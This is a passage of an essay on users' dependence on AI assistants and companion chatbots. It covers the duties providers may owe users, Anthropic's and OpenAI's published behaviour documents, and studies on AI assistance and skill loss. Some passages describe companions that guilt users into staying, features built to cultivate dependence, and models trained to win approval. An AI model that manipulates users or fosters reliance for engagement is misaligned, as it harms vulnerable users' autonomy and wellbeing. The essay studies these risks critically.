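Reflective endorsement is the approval users would give to their own reliance after informed reflection. It might satisfy both liberals, because the standard is the user's own, and care ethicists, because it protects self-direction. Some AI companies have written similar tests into the rules for their assistants.

A novelist gives her tax forms to an AI assistant every January and has forgotten how to fill them in. She has thought about the relevant facts, which are that she is legally responsible for mistakes, that the service may close, and that an accountant would charge her several hundred pounds. She still prefers to spend the week on her book. She has lost a skill, but she isn't dependent, because she could hire an accountant. Encouraging her to do a page herself each year would not serve any of her goals.

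A nineteen-year-old student takes an optional writing course because she wants to be a journalist. An assistant writes her first essay when she is ill, the next when she is behind, and then all the rest. She gets good marks, but by the summer she can't write an opening paragraph. If she thought about it, she would disapprove of her reliance, because the essays were supposed to teach her to write. Offering to comment on her drafts would serve an aim she already has. A classmate who wants to be a chemist and has to take the course might endorse the same reliance, though her college could still complain about cheating.

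The difference lies in what each person wants, which the provider can't tell from the request. It could guess, but Sugden objects that it is "straightforwardly paternalistic" to appeal to preferences that people supposedly have beneath their mistakes. Asking users is safer, because a company that guesses what they would want on reflection can easily act instead on what it wants for them or from them.

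### When dependence explains the approval

But asking may not help if the person is already dependent. Colburn discusses adaptive preferences, which people form unconsciously to fit the options they have. In the standard example, from the political theorist Jon Elster, a fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. The lonely man may likewise decide that people are tiresome and that he never liked company anyway. Xu and colleagues warn that someone who has gradually handed over his judgement to an AI may be entirely satisfied with the result.

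More reflection doesn't necessarily help. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but on reflection she disapproves of her reluctance, even though it seems closer to what she would want if she were free. So Colburn requires independence as well as endorsement, meaning that a person's reflection must be free of influences, such as covert ones, that stop her from deciding for herself.

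However, people can make the best of limited options without deceiving themselves. The man might say that he has tried two clubs, finds groups exhausting, and has decided the companion is good enough. Colburn would call this character planning, because he knows how his circumstances have shaped his preference and accepts it anyway. It would be insulting to tell him he only thinks so because he is lonely. Similar suspicion led to the court order against Mr Mazhar.

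What the man wanted before he downloaded the app doesn't settle the matter either. Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves* that after a life-changing experience, people may be happy with their choice whichever way they chose. If the companion has changed what he values, his earlier preferences don't obviously take priority over his current ones. If he tried a fortnight without it and missed it, that would show only that he was attached to it.

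It may be more useful to look at how the provider has treated him. Christman (2014), in *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism*, discusses a woman who has escaped forced prostitution and the aid worker who must decide whether to override her wishes. The aid worker's attitude can strengthen or undermine the woman's ability to decide for herself. A companion that keeps telling the man nobody else understands him does similar damage, and the provider then has little right to cite his approval in its defence. His approval deserves more trust if the provider has told him the facts, made it easy to leave and never disparaged his friends.

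Even with his wholehearted approval, the provider would still have some obligations to him. Mill, writing about contracts and marriage, held that anyone who encourages another person, by their conduct, to build plans around them takes on new obligations, which may be overridden but not ignored. If a company invited the man to spend his evenings with a companion for life, it would owe him more than a product that worked until the company switched it off.

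## The view that AI providers owe users help in relying less

A provider that invites people to rely on it may owe them more than a working product, but it is less clear how much more. At least five duties are possible. From the least demanding to the most, with the lonely man's companion as the example, they are:

1. The provider must not manipulate him. The companion never pleads with him to stay or hints that he will hurt it by logging off.
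2. The provider must not cultivate his dependence. It doesn't choose features because they will make the companion harder to give up.
3. The provider must disclose the risks. It tells him what researchers have found about heavy use, and that it may change the companion or close the service.
4. The provider must make leaving easy. He can cancel in a minute and keep a copy of his conversations, and he gets months of notice before any closure.
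5. The provider must help to build his capacity. If he wants to get back in touch with his brother, the companion helps him work out what to say, and it does less as he manages more.

Allowing dependence is different from cultivating it. Any companion that can comfort the man may become hard for him to give up, just as a good friend may. A provider cultivates his dependence if it adds a feature to make people less able to leave, or keeps a feature after learning that this is its main effect.

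### How far the arguments reach

The liberal argument supports the ban on manipulation and the duty to disclose. Mill's remarks on drink dealers also give some support to a ban on cultivating dependence. But the argument supports building users' capacities only when they ask for it, in which case teaching them is just providing the service they want.

Disclosure is easy, but it may not achieve much. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, point out that people can know they are talking to a machine and still become attached to it, so regular reminders will help only some of them. A warning that the company may close the service is more useful, because a user can act on it before arranging their evenings around the companion.

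Goodin's account of exploitable dependence is the best argument for making a provider easy to leave. If the man could move the companion's memories to another service, the provider would have less power over him, even if he needed company just as much. Disability activists have a similar reason to favour easy exit, since they want people to control the help they use. But they would distrust a provider that withdrew help on its own timetable, much as the accountant distrusts an agency that puts her to bed at eight.

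The provider is obliged to make the man better at something only if we also accept the claim, from Miller, Mackenzie and other writers on care, that helpers should preserve or build the other person's capacity. Their argument assumes that the helper already has a protective duty, which a provider may deny. On Goodin's theory, a provider does have one, because its choices can matter so much to its users. For example, the decision by Soulmate's owners to close it affected Mike more than almost anything his acquaintances could have done.

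Together these arguments make a case for the most demanding duty, at least for abilities that users want to have or need to direct their own lives. They don't justify requiring the novelist to fill in a page of her tax return herself.

A single design can help a very large number of users, which partly answers the objection that a provider can't look after the growth of several hundred million strangers. Staff can't give each user individual attention, but a company that designs one good way of asking students whether they want an answer or a hint has designed it for all of them. A care worker, by contrast, has less time for other residents when helping one. The duty would be excessive if it required the provider to succeed with every user, or to have someone read every conversation, which most users would hate.

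### Teachers

Teachers are the obvious model for this duty, since good ones aim to become unnecessary to their pupils. In *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone and stepped in when the child got stuck. The researchers called this support scaffolding. It was meant partly to make the task less stressful, but they saw a risk that easing the stress would make the child too dependent on the tutor.

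The study described good tutoring but had no untutored group for comparison, so it can't show that fading works. Wood and two colleagues came closer to showing this in 1978, when they compared four ways of teaching young children a construction task. The children did best on their own afterwards if the tutor had given more help after a failure and less after a success.

An AI assistant could follow the same rule without getting impatient. But the tutor could watch the child's hands, while an assistant has only what the student types, which may not show whether she struggled with the essay for two hours before asking or didn't try at all. The tutor also knew that the child was there to learn. A provider that receives a request for a letter can't tell whether it comes from an aspiring journalist or from a shopkeeper who just needs a leaking roof fixed.

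The objection that providers know too little about their users rules out fading, or gradually withdrawing help, as a general default, because fading would insult the shopkeeper. The objection is much weaker against a company that sells a homework tutor or a language course, because its customers show that they want to learn by buying the product. Such a company has the same duty as the private tutor whose pupil can no longer start a problem alone. A general assistant can ask users whether they are trying to learn. If a student says she is, the provider can no longer claim not to know.

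Fading also suits some kinds of dependence better than others. A student can outgrow the need for hints on opening paragraphs. The anxious children in Lebowitz's trial learned to do without reassurance, so people may be able to outgrow some emotional dependence too. But people don't usually outgrow wanting someone to talk to in the evening, so a companion that talked to the man a little less each week would help him only if he had somebody else to talk to.

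### Counsellors and psychologists

Counselling is closer to what companion chatbots do, and its professional bodies have rules about when and how to end it. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, as amended in 2017, requires psychologists to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the patient no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed. They should normally discuss the ending with the patient first and suggest other providers where appropriate. They also have to make reasonable plans for the patient's care in case illness or retirement interrupts their work.

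In its 1995 code, the American Counseling Association told counsellors to avoid fostering dependent relationships. Its 2014 code refers instead to promoting healthy relationships. The later wording seems better, since a patient halfway through treatment may be right to depend heavily on a counsellor. The 2014 code also forbids counsellors to abandon their clients.

The provider of a companion app resembles a counsellor. Its users tell it things they tell nobody else, they learn nothing comparable about it in return, and it may earn more the longer they keep coming. By the psychologists' standard, closing the app without helping users find other support would be a serious failure.

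But therapy treats a problem and is complete when the problem is gone. The lonely man hasn't asked for treatment, and nobody expects a friend to stop visiting him once he has cheered up. A psychologist also has years of training in judging when a patient is ready to stop. If a provider adopted the duty to end therapy, it would be making clinical decisions about people it has never assessed. The rules about notice, alternatives and continuity apply much better to AI companions, because they protect the man whether the companion acts as his therapist or just keeps him company.

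Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), an opinion post, proposes sorting these cases by function. Companies whose AI offers therapy would have to meet the licensing and oversight rules for human therapists, and an AI that interacts emotionally with children would be held to a human caregiver's duty of care. This works for a product sold as therapy but less well for a general assistant, which one person may use for counselling and another for finding synonyms. The post also reports a UK survey of 750 people in which nearly 1 in 20 relied on AI for emotional support, and some of them may well have been using products not designed for it.

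The man is vulnerable to the company because it takes his money, stores his confidences and decides whether the companion will be there tomorrow. Some people will object that a counsellor's duties come from a relationship, and that nobody can have a relationship with software. They are right about the software, at least if the companion has no interests or intentions of its own. It can't love the man too possessively, as Mrs Fidget loved her family, or decide to let him go. But he is still vulnerable to the company, however one describes his feelings for the companion.

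### Fiduciaries

The law requires a fiduciary, such as a trustee or a solicitor, to put another person's interests first in the matters that person has entrusted to them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe a limited version of this duty to the people whose personal data they hold. According to Fraser and colleagues, Frei and Sparzynski have recently argued that companion chatbot providers should have a fiduciary duty because users who are especially vulnerable online can legitimately expect a platform to act in their best interests.

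In both relationships, the weaker party can't easily check whether their trust is warranted. A client can't tell whether her solicitor recommends a lawsuit to help her or to earn fees. Likewise, the man can't tell whether the companion mentions his late wife because the subject comforts him or because it keeps him talking.

A duty of loyalty would forbid a provider to cultivate dependence for profit and require it to be candid about conflicts of interest. It would also support making it easy for users to leave, as a solicitor must usually hand over a client's papers when the client goes elsewhere. But it wouldn't require the provider to help users become more capable themselves. A loyal solicitor has no duty to teach her clients law, and a client may rely on her for forty years without anything going wrong.

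The analogy between AI providers and fiduciaries is weakest over money. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company makes more money when users stay longer, a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with the directors' duty to shareholders. Law firms and banks also make profits, so this conflict doesn't always prevent a business from being loyal to its clients. But a client pays her solicitor for advice, whereas some online services earn their money from the time people spend on them, so disloyalty to users is close to their normal way of making money.

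### Appropriate relationships with an assistant

Each analogy is based on a human role, but an AI assistant may play several of those roles in an afternoon. Arianna Manzini and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, took a broader approach in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024). They asked what makes a relationship between a user and an AI assistant appropriate, starting from four values that mark good relationships between people: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care.

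They then described four ways relationships with assistants can go wrong. An assistant may cause its user direct emotional or physical harm, or limit the user's chances of personal development. The relationship may exploit the user's emotional dependence. It may also leave the user materially dependent on an assistant whose developer has not adequately committed to the user's needs.

Unlike the teacher analogy, the worry about material dependence suggests that a provider may do more for a user by being dependable than by helping her rely on it less. Suppose the accountant who employs three personal assistants uses an AI service to arrange their shifts and order her supplies, and over two years she builds her whole week around it. She doesn't want to learn to manage without the service, but she does need it to keep running, or enough warning to replace it.

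Manzini and colleagues' values, though easy to accept, can conflict in the cases where a provider most needs guidance. Respect for the man's autonomy is a reason to leave his evenings alone, but asking about his brother may help him flourish. The most plausible way to serve both values is to ask occasionally and accept his answer, roughly as a considerate friend would.

### Products that users outgrow

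Xiao and Calvo (2026), in *AI as Relational Translator*, propose an AI system that they would judge successful if users relied on it less and had more contact with other people offline. They designed it for first-generation East Asian migrants in Western countries, who may live far from the people they would normally turn to. If a user said "I'm fine", the system would check, because people may hide distress to avoid burdening others. It would also offer more than one reading of a family quarrel and help the user talk to the relatives or friends concerned. Over time, it would teach general principles instead of supplying solutions, and gradually reduce its help.

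Measuring both outcomes is wise, because a fall in use might only mean that people disliked the system. But the design is still a concept, and nobody has tested whether it would have either effect. When its parts disagree, its rules also put safety, expert opinion and cultural fit ahead of the user's autonomy, which is the deciding factor only when several low-risk options remain. A system built that way might keep steering a woman towards relatives she has good reason to avoid. Xiao and Calvo try to guard against this by presenting its suggestions as invitations that users can decline.

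Some young adults like the idea of an AI assistant that reduces its help over time. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, interviewed 17 people in the United States, aged 20 to 25, with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. Each chose two of four situations and arranged cards on a board to show what an AI and other people should do. Those who chose learning to handle emotions wanted exercises, role-play and feedback, then less help from the AI as they improved. One compared this to taking off training wheels. Another thought the AI should perhaps stop responding when the same question kept coming up.

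These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Liu and Ishfaq had already described the aim in the situation as needing the AI less over time. With 17 people, the study also couldn't show how common the wish is. It is more useful for suggesting what building capacity might involve. Several participants wanted help finding words before a difficult conversation, which they would then rephrase in their own way. One had learned from repeated use how to structure a disagreement with her family. Such help can make people more capable even if they don't use the chatbot any less often.

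The study also shows why the speed of withdrawal matters. Refusing to answer a repeated question might push a student to think for herself, but someone who asks the same question every night may be the person in the most trouble. A provider should therefore let users choose whether and how quickly it reduces its help, and should not reduce help in emergencies.

If a company helps people need its product less and a competitor doesn't, the company may lose both the users who improve and those who find the competitor more fun. Driving schools survive even though they lose every successful pupil, because pupils pay them to reach a specific goal and recommend them afterwards. A tutoring app could work the same way. A companion app sold by monthly subscription has no such goal, so its provider has more reason to worry about losing users.

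Competition still doesn't excuse manipulation, just as it doesn't excuse a shop that gives customers less than they paid for. It does limit how much one company can do to build its users' capacity to manage without it, since a provider that goes out of business can't help anyone, and its users may move to a worse one. A rule that bound every provider would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, so the objection is partly an argument for regulation.

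### An open-ended duty of care

Fraser and colleagues compared early regulation of companion chatbots in Australia, California and New York with OpenAI's voluntary measures. They concluded that both focus on particular risks and do little about the power that companies gain over people who feel attached to their products. They propose adding a general duty of care, under which a provider would have to do what it reasonably can to avoid harm it could foresee, and would also have to serve its users' best interests. They base this on the principle that those who benefit from the reliance of less powerful people take on obligations to them.

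Fraser and colleagues deliberately leave the duty open-ended, so following a checklist wouldn't be enough to meet it. The UK set out to impose a broad duty of care on online platforms, but pressure for legal certainty turned it into a set of fairly specific rules, and platforms that follow them gain protection against liability. Fraser and colleagues expect providers to resist an open-ended duty, since companies want to know in advance what they can be liable for. That is a fair concern about a new duty, although doctors and drivers have long had to take reasonable care without a complete list of what it involves. Fraser and colleagues suggest that regulators and industry write guidance together, and leave a full theory of the duty to later work.

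The duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm is the more convincing half of the proposal. It would plausibly cover manipulation, features that cultivate dependence, undisclosed risks and abrupt closures. It might sometimes also cover the loss of users' own abilities, such as when a provider knows that its homework app is leaving children unable to start a problem.

A duty to act in users' "best interests" is riskier. The same standard led to the order that sent Mr Mazhar to hospital against his will. A provider applying it might conclude that the lonely man would be better off without a companion after nine o'clock. The duty would be safer if it referred to users' interests as they see them, and if it said that an adult who knows the risks may keep relying on the AI.

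### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Two large providers have published documents that bear on these duties. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should normally just supply the code. This changes if the person has said that they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

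They apply a similar idea to emotional support. They think Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. They don't want Claude to optimise for engagement or reliance, and they want people to return to it only for the reason people return to a trusted friend, which is that the friend does them good. But they are wary of automatic referrals, because they think a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs.

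OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces five underlying values, including human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model supports human agency when it helps people get better at understanding things, making their own choices and acting on them. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work that people can rely on. The student who wants to write needs support for her agency, while the accountant who wants her shifts arranged correctly needs care.

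OpenAI's Model Spec limits the aim of strengthening people's ability to act for themselves, which on its own sounds like a full duty to build capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has already made. According to the Spec, a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

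Neither company, then, requires users to become independent, and both leave the final decision with the user. Anthropic gives Claude somewhat more room to act on what it infers about a person's interests. That could help the aspiring journalist who never thinks to mention her ambition, but it also risks the mistake Sugden warned about, attributing to people preferences they don't have. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The man who is happy with his companion and has stopped ringing his brother is a difficult case under either document.

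The companies have similar aims on engagement. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it intends to optimise for benefit to users, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, adds that ChatGPT should be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". These aims amount to a promise not to cultivate dependence. The promise's value depends on who decides whether time spent in conversation has benefited the user.

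The documents also focus more on how a model should respond to users than on what happens when users leave. Notice of closures, copies of conversations and the wording of notifications depend on decisions by the company's managers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of the rules in OpenAI's Spec. If that includes the rules on human agency, a company that builds a companion on OpenAI's model might be able to relax them.

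### What the companies have done

AI providers' published aims are easier to find than evidence of how they act. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that the company worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour in sensitive conversations. Search Engine Journal reported that the company trained the model to notice when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with other people and professional help. OpenAI calls such use "emotional reliance" when the user shows signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace support from people or interfere with daily life.

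The figure suggests that OpenAI can change how its models reply when it tries. But the company chose the desired behaviour and ran the evaluation itself, with clinicians reviewing responses. The evaluation also measured what ChatGPT wrote, not what users did next. Every night for a year, ChatGPT might kindly suggest that a man ring his brother, and he might never do it. The update came a year before the new Spec, so it can't show whether OpenAI follows the values it announced in October 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI itself says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

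Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's measures the most sophisticated attempt yet to address unhealthy relationships with chatbots. These measures include moving users in severe distress to a less emotive model, though OpenAI admits that distress is still difficult to detect reliably. Fraser and colleagues object that nobody can enforce the measures and that outsiders have little means of checking how consistently OpenAI applies them.

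Askell and Carlsmith likewise warn that Claude may not live up to its constitution, and say that Anthropic will be open about the gaps, for example in its published model reports. Users in *Who's in Charge?* gave high approval to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude, which is one reason to look for such gaps. A company that trained its models mainly to win approval could therefore encourage the reliance it says it doesn't want.

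To find out whether an assistant helps people rely on it less where they want to, a provider would have to ask users what they hope to be able to do, then check months later whether they can do it without the assistant. Providers are better placed than anyone to run that study because they already have the users and can vary the product.

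## Whether AI assistance weakens people's skills

The case for requiring AI providers to build users' capacity is weaker if their assistants leave people as capable as before. A shopkeeper who has an assistant write a letter, but could still write one herself, has lost no skill that the provider would need to help her rebuild. If assistants do weaken skills, users need to know that to make an informed choice, and a provider that knows it and doesn't tell them is harder to excuse. So far, some studies have found that AI assistance harms skills, some that it improves them, and some that it has no effect. Much of the difference seems to come from whether people ask the AI for explanations or for finished work.

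### What an unaided test can show

Researchers usually measure skill by taking the AI away and testing people. A low score can mean that someone never learned the skill, lost it, or still has it but didn't use it. The student who let an assistant write all her essays never learned to write them. A doctor who stops looking closely because software looks for her may lose a skill she had. The nursing home residents who did more for themselves once staff encouraged them seem mostly to have kept their skills but stopped using them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a test from before people had the AI and a way to check whether those who do badly recover with a little practice or a reason to try.

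A low score on an unaided test matters only if the person will have to work without AI, will have to check the AI's work, or wants the ability for its own sake. The service may fail on the day of a deadline, or the AI may make mistakes that only someone with the skill can catch. An aspiring journalist wants to write well however well an assistant can write. But it would hardly matter if a clerk who has grown slow at writing delivery notices did badly on such a test.

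### Learning with an AI's help

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early trial of two maths tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4, held at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. During the practice, some classes had only their books and notes, and others had a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had a chatbot that was given the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

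In practice sessions, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils with books alone, and those with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain chatbot's users scored 17% lower than the pupils with books. That is about 5 marks out of 100, against an average of 32, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 marks. The pupils who had used the hint-giving tutor did about as well as those with books.

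The plain chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time. Its mistakes badly hurt pupils' practice marks but explained little of their lower exam marks, so Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that pupils used it as a crutch. If they are right, a more accurate model wouldn't help, because pupils could copy from it with even less thought. Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam performance. Providers therefore can't assume that learners will notice how the help affects their learning.

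Adults learning on the job can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, a gap that chance would produce about once in a hundred times. Those with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

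The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need to check what an AI has written. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked:

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
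| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. However, the groups are very small, and keener programmers may have chosen the better methods.

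Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in randomly chosen sessions could use AI, which in practice meant ChatGPT with GPT-4o. On a test right afterwards, these students scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. More of them broke the rules on that test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. On a surprise test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group still scored about 4 points higher. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about seven times in a hundred.

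Incentives may explain why these students gained while the programmers lost. Contractor and Reyes ran a prize draw in which better scores earned more tickets, and most students used the full 35 minutes with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told participants to finish as fast as they could, which gave them a strong reason to let the AI do the work. The Middlebury students mostly asked the AI for explanations, and only about one AI user in eleven just had it write for them. Those students handed in much better essays than the students without AI, but they had no advantage when they wrote without AI a week later.

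Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other trials that compared students who had AI with students who didn't. On average, AI raised unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. That gain would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 past seven or eight classmates. Results varied widely, and several trials found no effect. Franco and colleagues had 572 students at the University of Nottingham study Esperanto, and those with ChatGPT did no better or worse on the exam. Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave some beginners aged 10 to 17 an early OpenAI coding model over ten sessions. These children did far better than the others while they had it, and about as well on a test without it.

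Most such studies are also short and small. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked at 44 studies of learning from an earlier review and found that 31 lasted eight weeks or less. Groups typically had about 35 students.

### Giving up sooner

Help can also affect how hard people try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on American adults with a newer model, GPT-5. In the first, on fractions, the people who had used AI did much worse once they lost it, but the rules for excluding participants had removed more weak performers from the other group. The second experiment corrected this and compared 585 people who worked through 11 fraction problems with or without the assistant, then did three more alone. Those who had lost the assistant got 71% right,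 against 77% for the rest. They also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance. The gaps were wider in the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension with 168 people. Those who had lost the assistant got 76% of the questions right and skipped 8%, while the rest got 89% right and skipped 1%.

People don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the result probably doesn't reflect lost skill. The people without AI had just practised on 11 problems, while most of those with it had asked for the answers. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so they had little reason to keep trying after losing the assistant without warning. The result resembles the jigsaw experiment, in which a few short sessions of hands-on help left nursing home residents worse at a puzzle. As in that experiment, Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't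 know whether the effect would last even a few hours. People who said they had asked mainly for hints did about as well as those who had never had the assistant, but they had chosen to work that way, so asking for hints may not be the reason.

### Two years of homework

In a much longer study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months and compared how marks changed as different pupils took up AI at different times. The Decoder reports that the share who said they used AI rose from almost none to about 80%, and that Doubao and DeepSeek were among the most popular tools. Homework marks rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Marks fell by 18% in high school entrance exams and by 24% in college entrance exams. The full loss took about two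 years to appear, so an eight-week trial would have missed much of it.

These losses are very large, and pupils weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. Contractor and Reyes note that the loss was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as other pupils scored the same. Either copying or boredom could produce this pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) supports the copying explanation with data from a commercial maths platform, where students spent less time on the kinds of problem AI could easily solve and learned less from them. That study wasn't randomised either, but it covers millions of answers and nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

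### Skilled people

Pupils who copy their homework fail to learn a skill, which is different from losing one. The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. This single-purpose software has little in common with a chatbot, but it takes over part of the doctor's skilled work.

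In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to get bowel cancer later, so a real fall would matter a great deal. But this was a simple before-and-after comparison, so a change of season or in the mix of patients could also have caused the fall.

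A Norwegian trial found no such fall (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change from before to after in either group.

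This is only mildly reassuring, because the figures are still consistent with a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors. Those doctors also found no more growths with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady, though improvement from experience over that time may have masked a loss.

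Timing could reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations in months when they were using the software for others, and the Norwegians did theirs after the software had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any weakening may wear off after removal. If so, the Polish doctors still had their skill but had got out of the habit of using it, though the patients they examined unaided in those months would still have been worse off. A hospital with the software in every room would need to worry about unaided detection mainly when the software stops working, or if doctors stop looking for growths that it misses.

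### Designs that protect learning

A provider that wants to protect learning can withhold answers, guide how people use them, or make people work alone first. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. The steering improved later test scores in four, including the Turkish trial that used hints. The largest effect came from a small study by Hou and colleagues of 95 undergraduates reviewing construction engineering. Students who followed a structured sequence of prompts learned much more than those who had only lecture slides, while those who used the AI as they liked gained almost nothing.

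In the other two experiments, trying to make AI help students learn was not enough to improve their results. Bassner and colleagues compared a specially built programming tutor with ordinary ChatGPT at the Technical University of Munich. Students who used either one learned no more than students who used no AI. In the Esperanto study, written advice on using ChatGPT to learn led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

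Making people think before they get AI help can also backfire. Fischer and colleagues gave students in Berlin a GPT-4-based tutor for studying an economics textbook. Students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had only the textbook. Those who first had to read alone for ten minutes scored only 0.13 higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who don't understand the material may gain little from spending ten minutes alone with it.

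Products built for teaching have done well in larger trials. In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM team ran a trial with 1,423 pupils that used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of the weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Contractor and Reyes put the gain over ordinary lessons at 0.26 standard deviations. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Students learned about as much from AI as from people, to within a quarter of a standard deviation, and each AI tutor needed only two prompts, one for planning lessons and one for teaching them. A provider can also help students learn without refusing any requests. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam when the tutor tailored the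 order of practice problems to each student, with no extra lesson time.

These designs have smaller drawbacks than one might expect. The Turkish tutor raised practice marks more than the plain chatbot did, but teachers had to write out solutions and common mistakes for each problem, which nobody could do for every question people ask a general assistant. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the three ways of working that were associated with good quiz scores took 13% to 23% longer than delegating everything. An employer might reasonably accept the extra time for a trainee but not for someone who will never use the library again. There is less evidence about satisfaction. Students at Middlebury enjoyed the task 11% more when they could use AI, but they could use it however they liked, so the result doesn't show whether users would accept an assistant that gives hints if a rival gave them answers.

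It is also unclear how far the results apply to newer models. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pools studies of university students, found no detectable difference between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT. Companies have since released far more capable systems that can carry out a whole project. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from those, because users no longer have to work out what to ask.

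### What each view can claim

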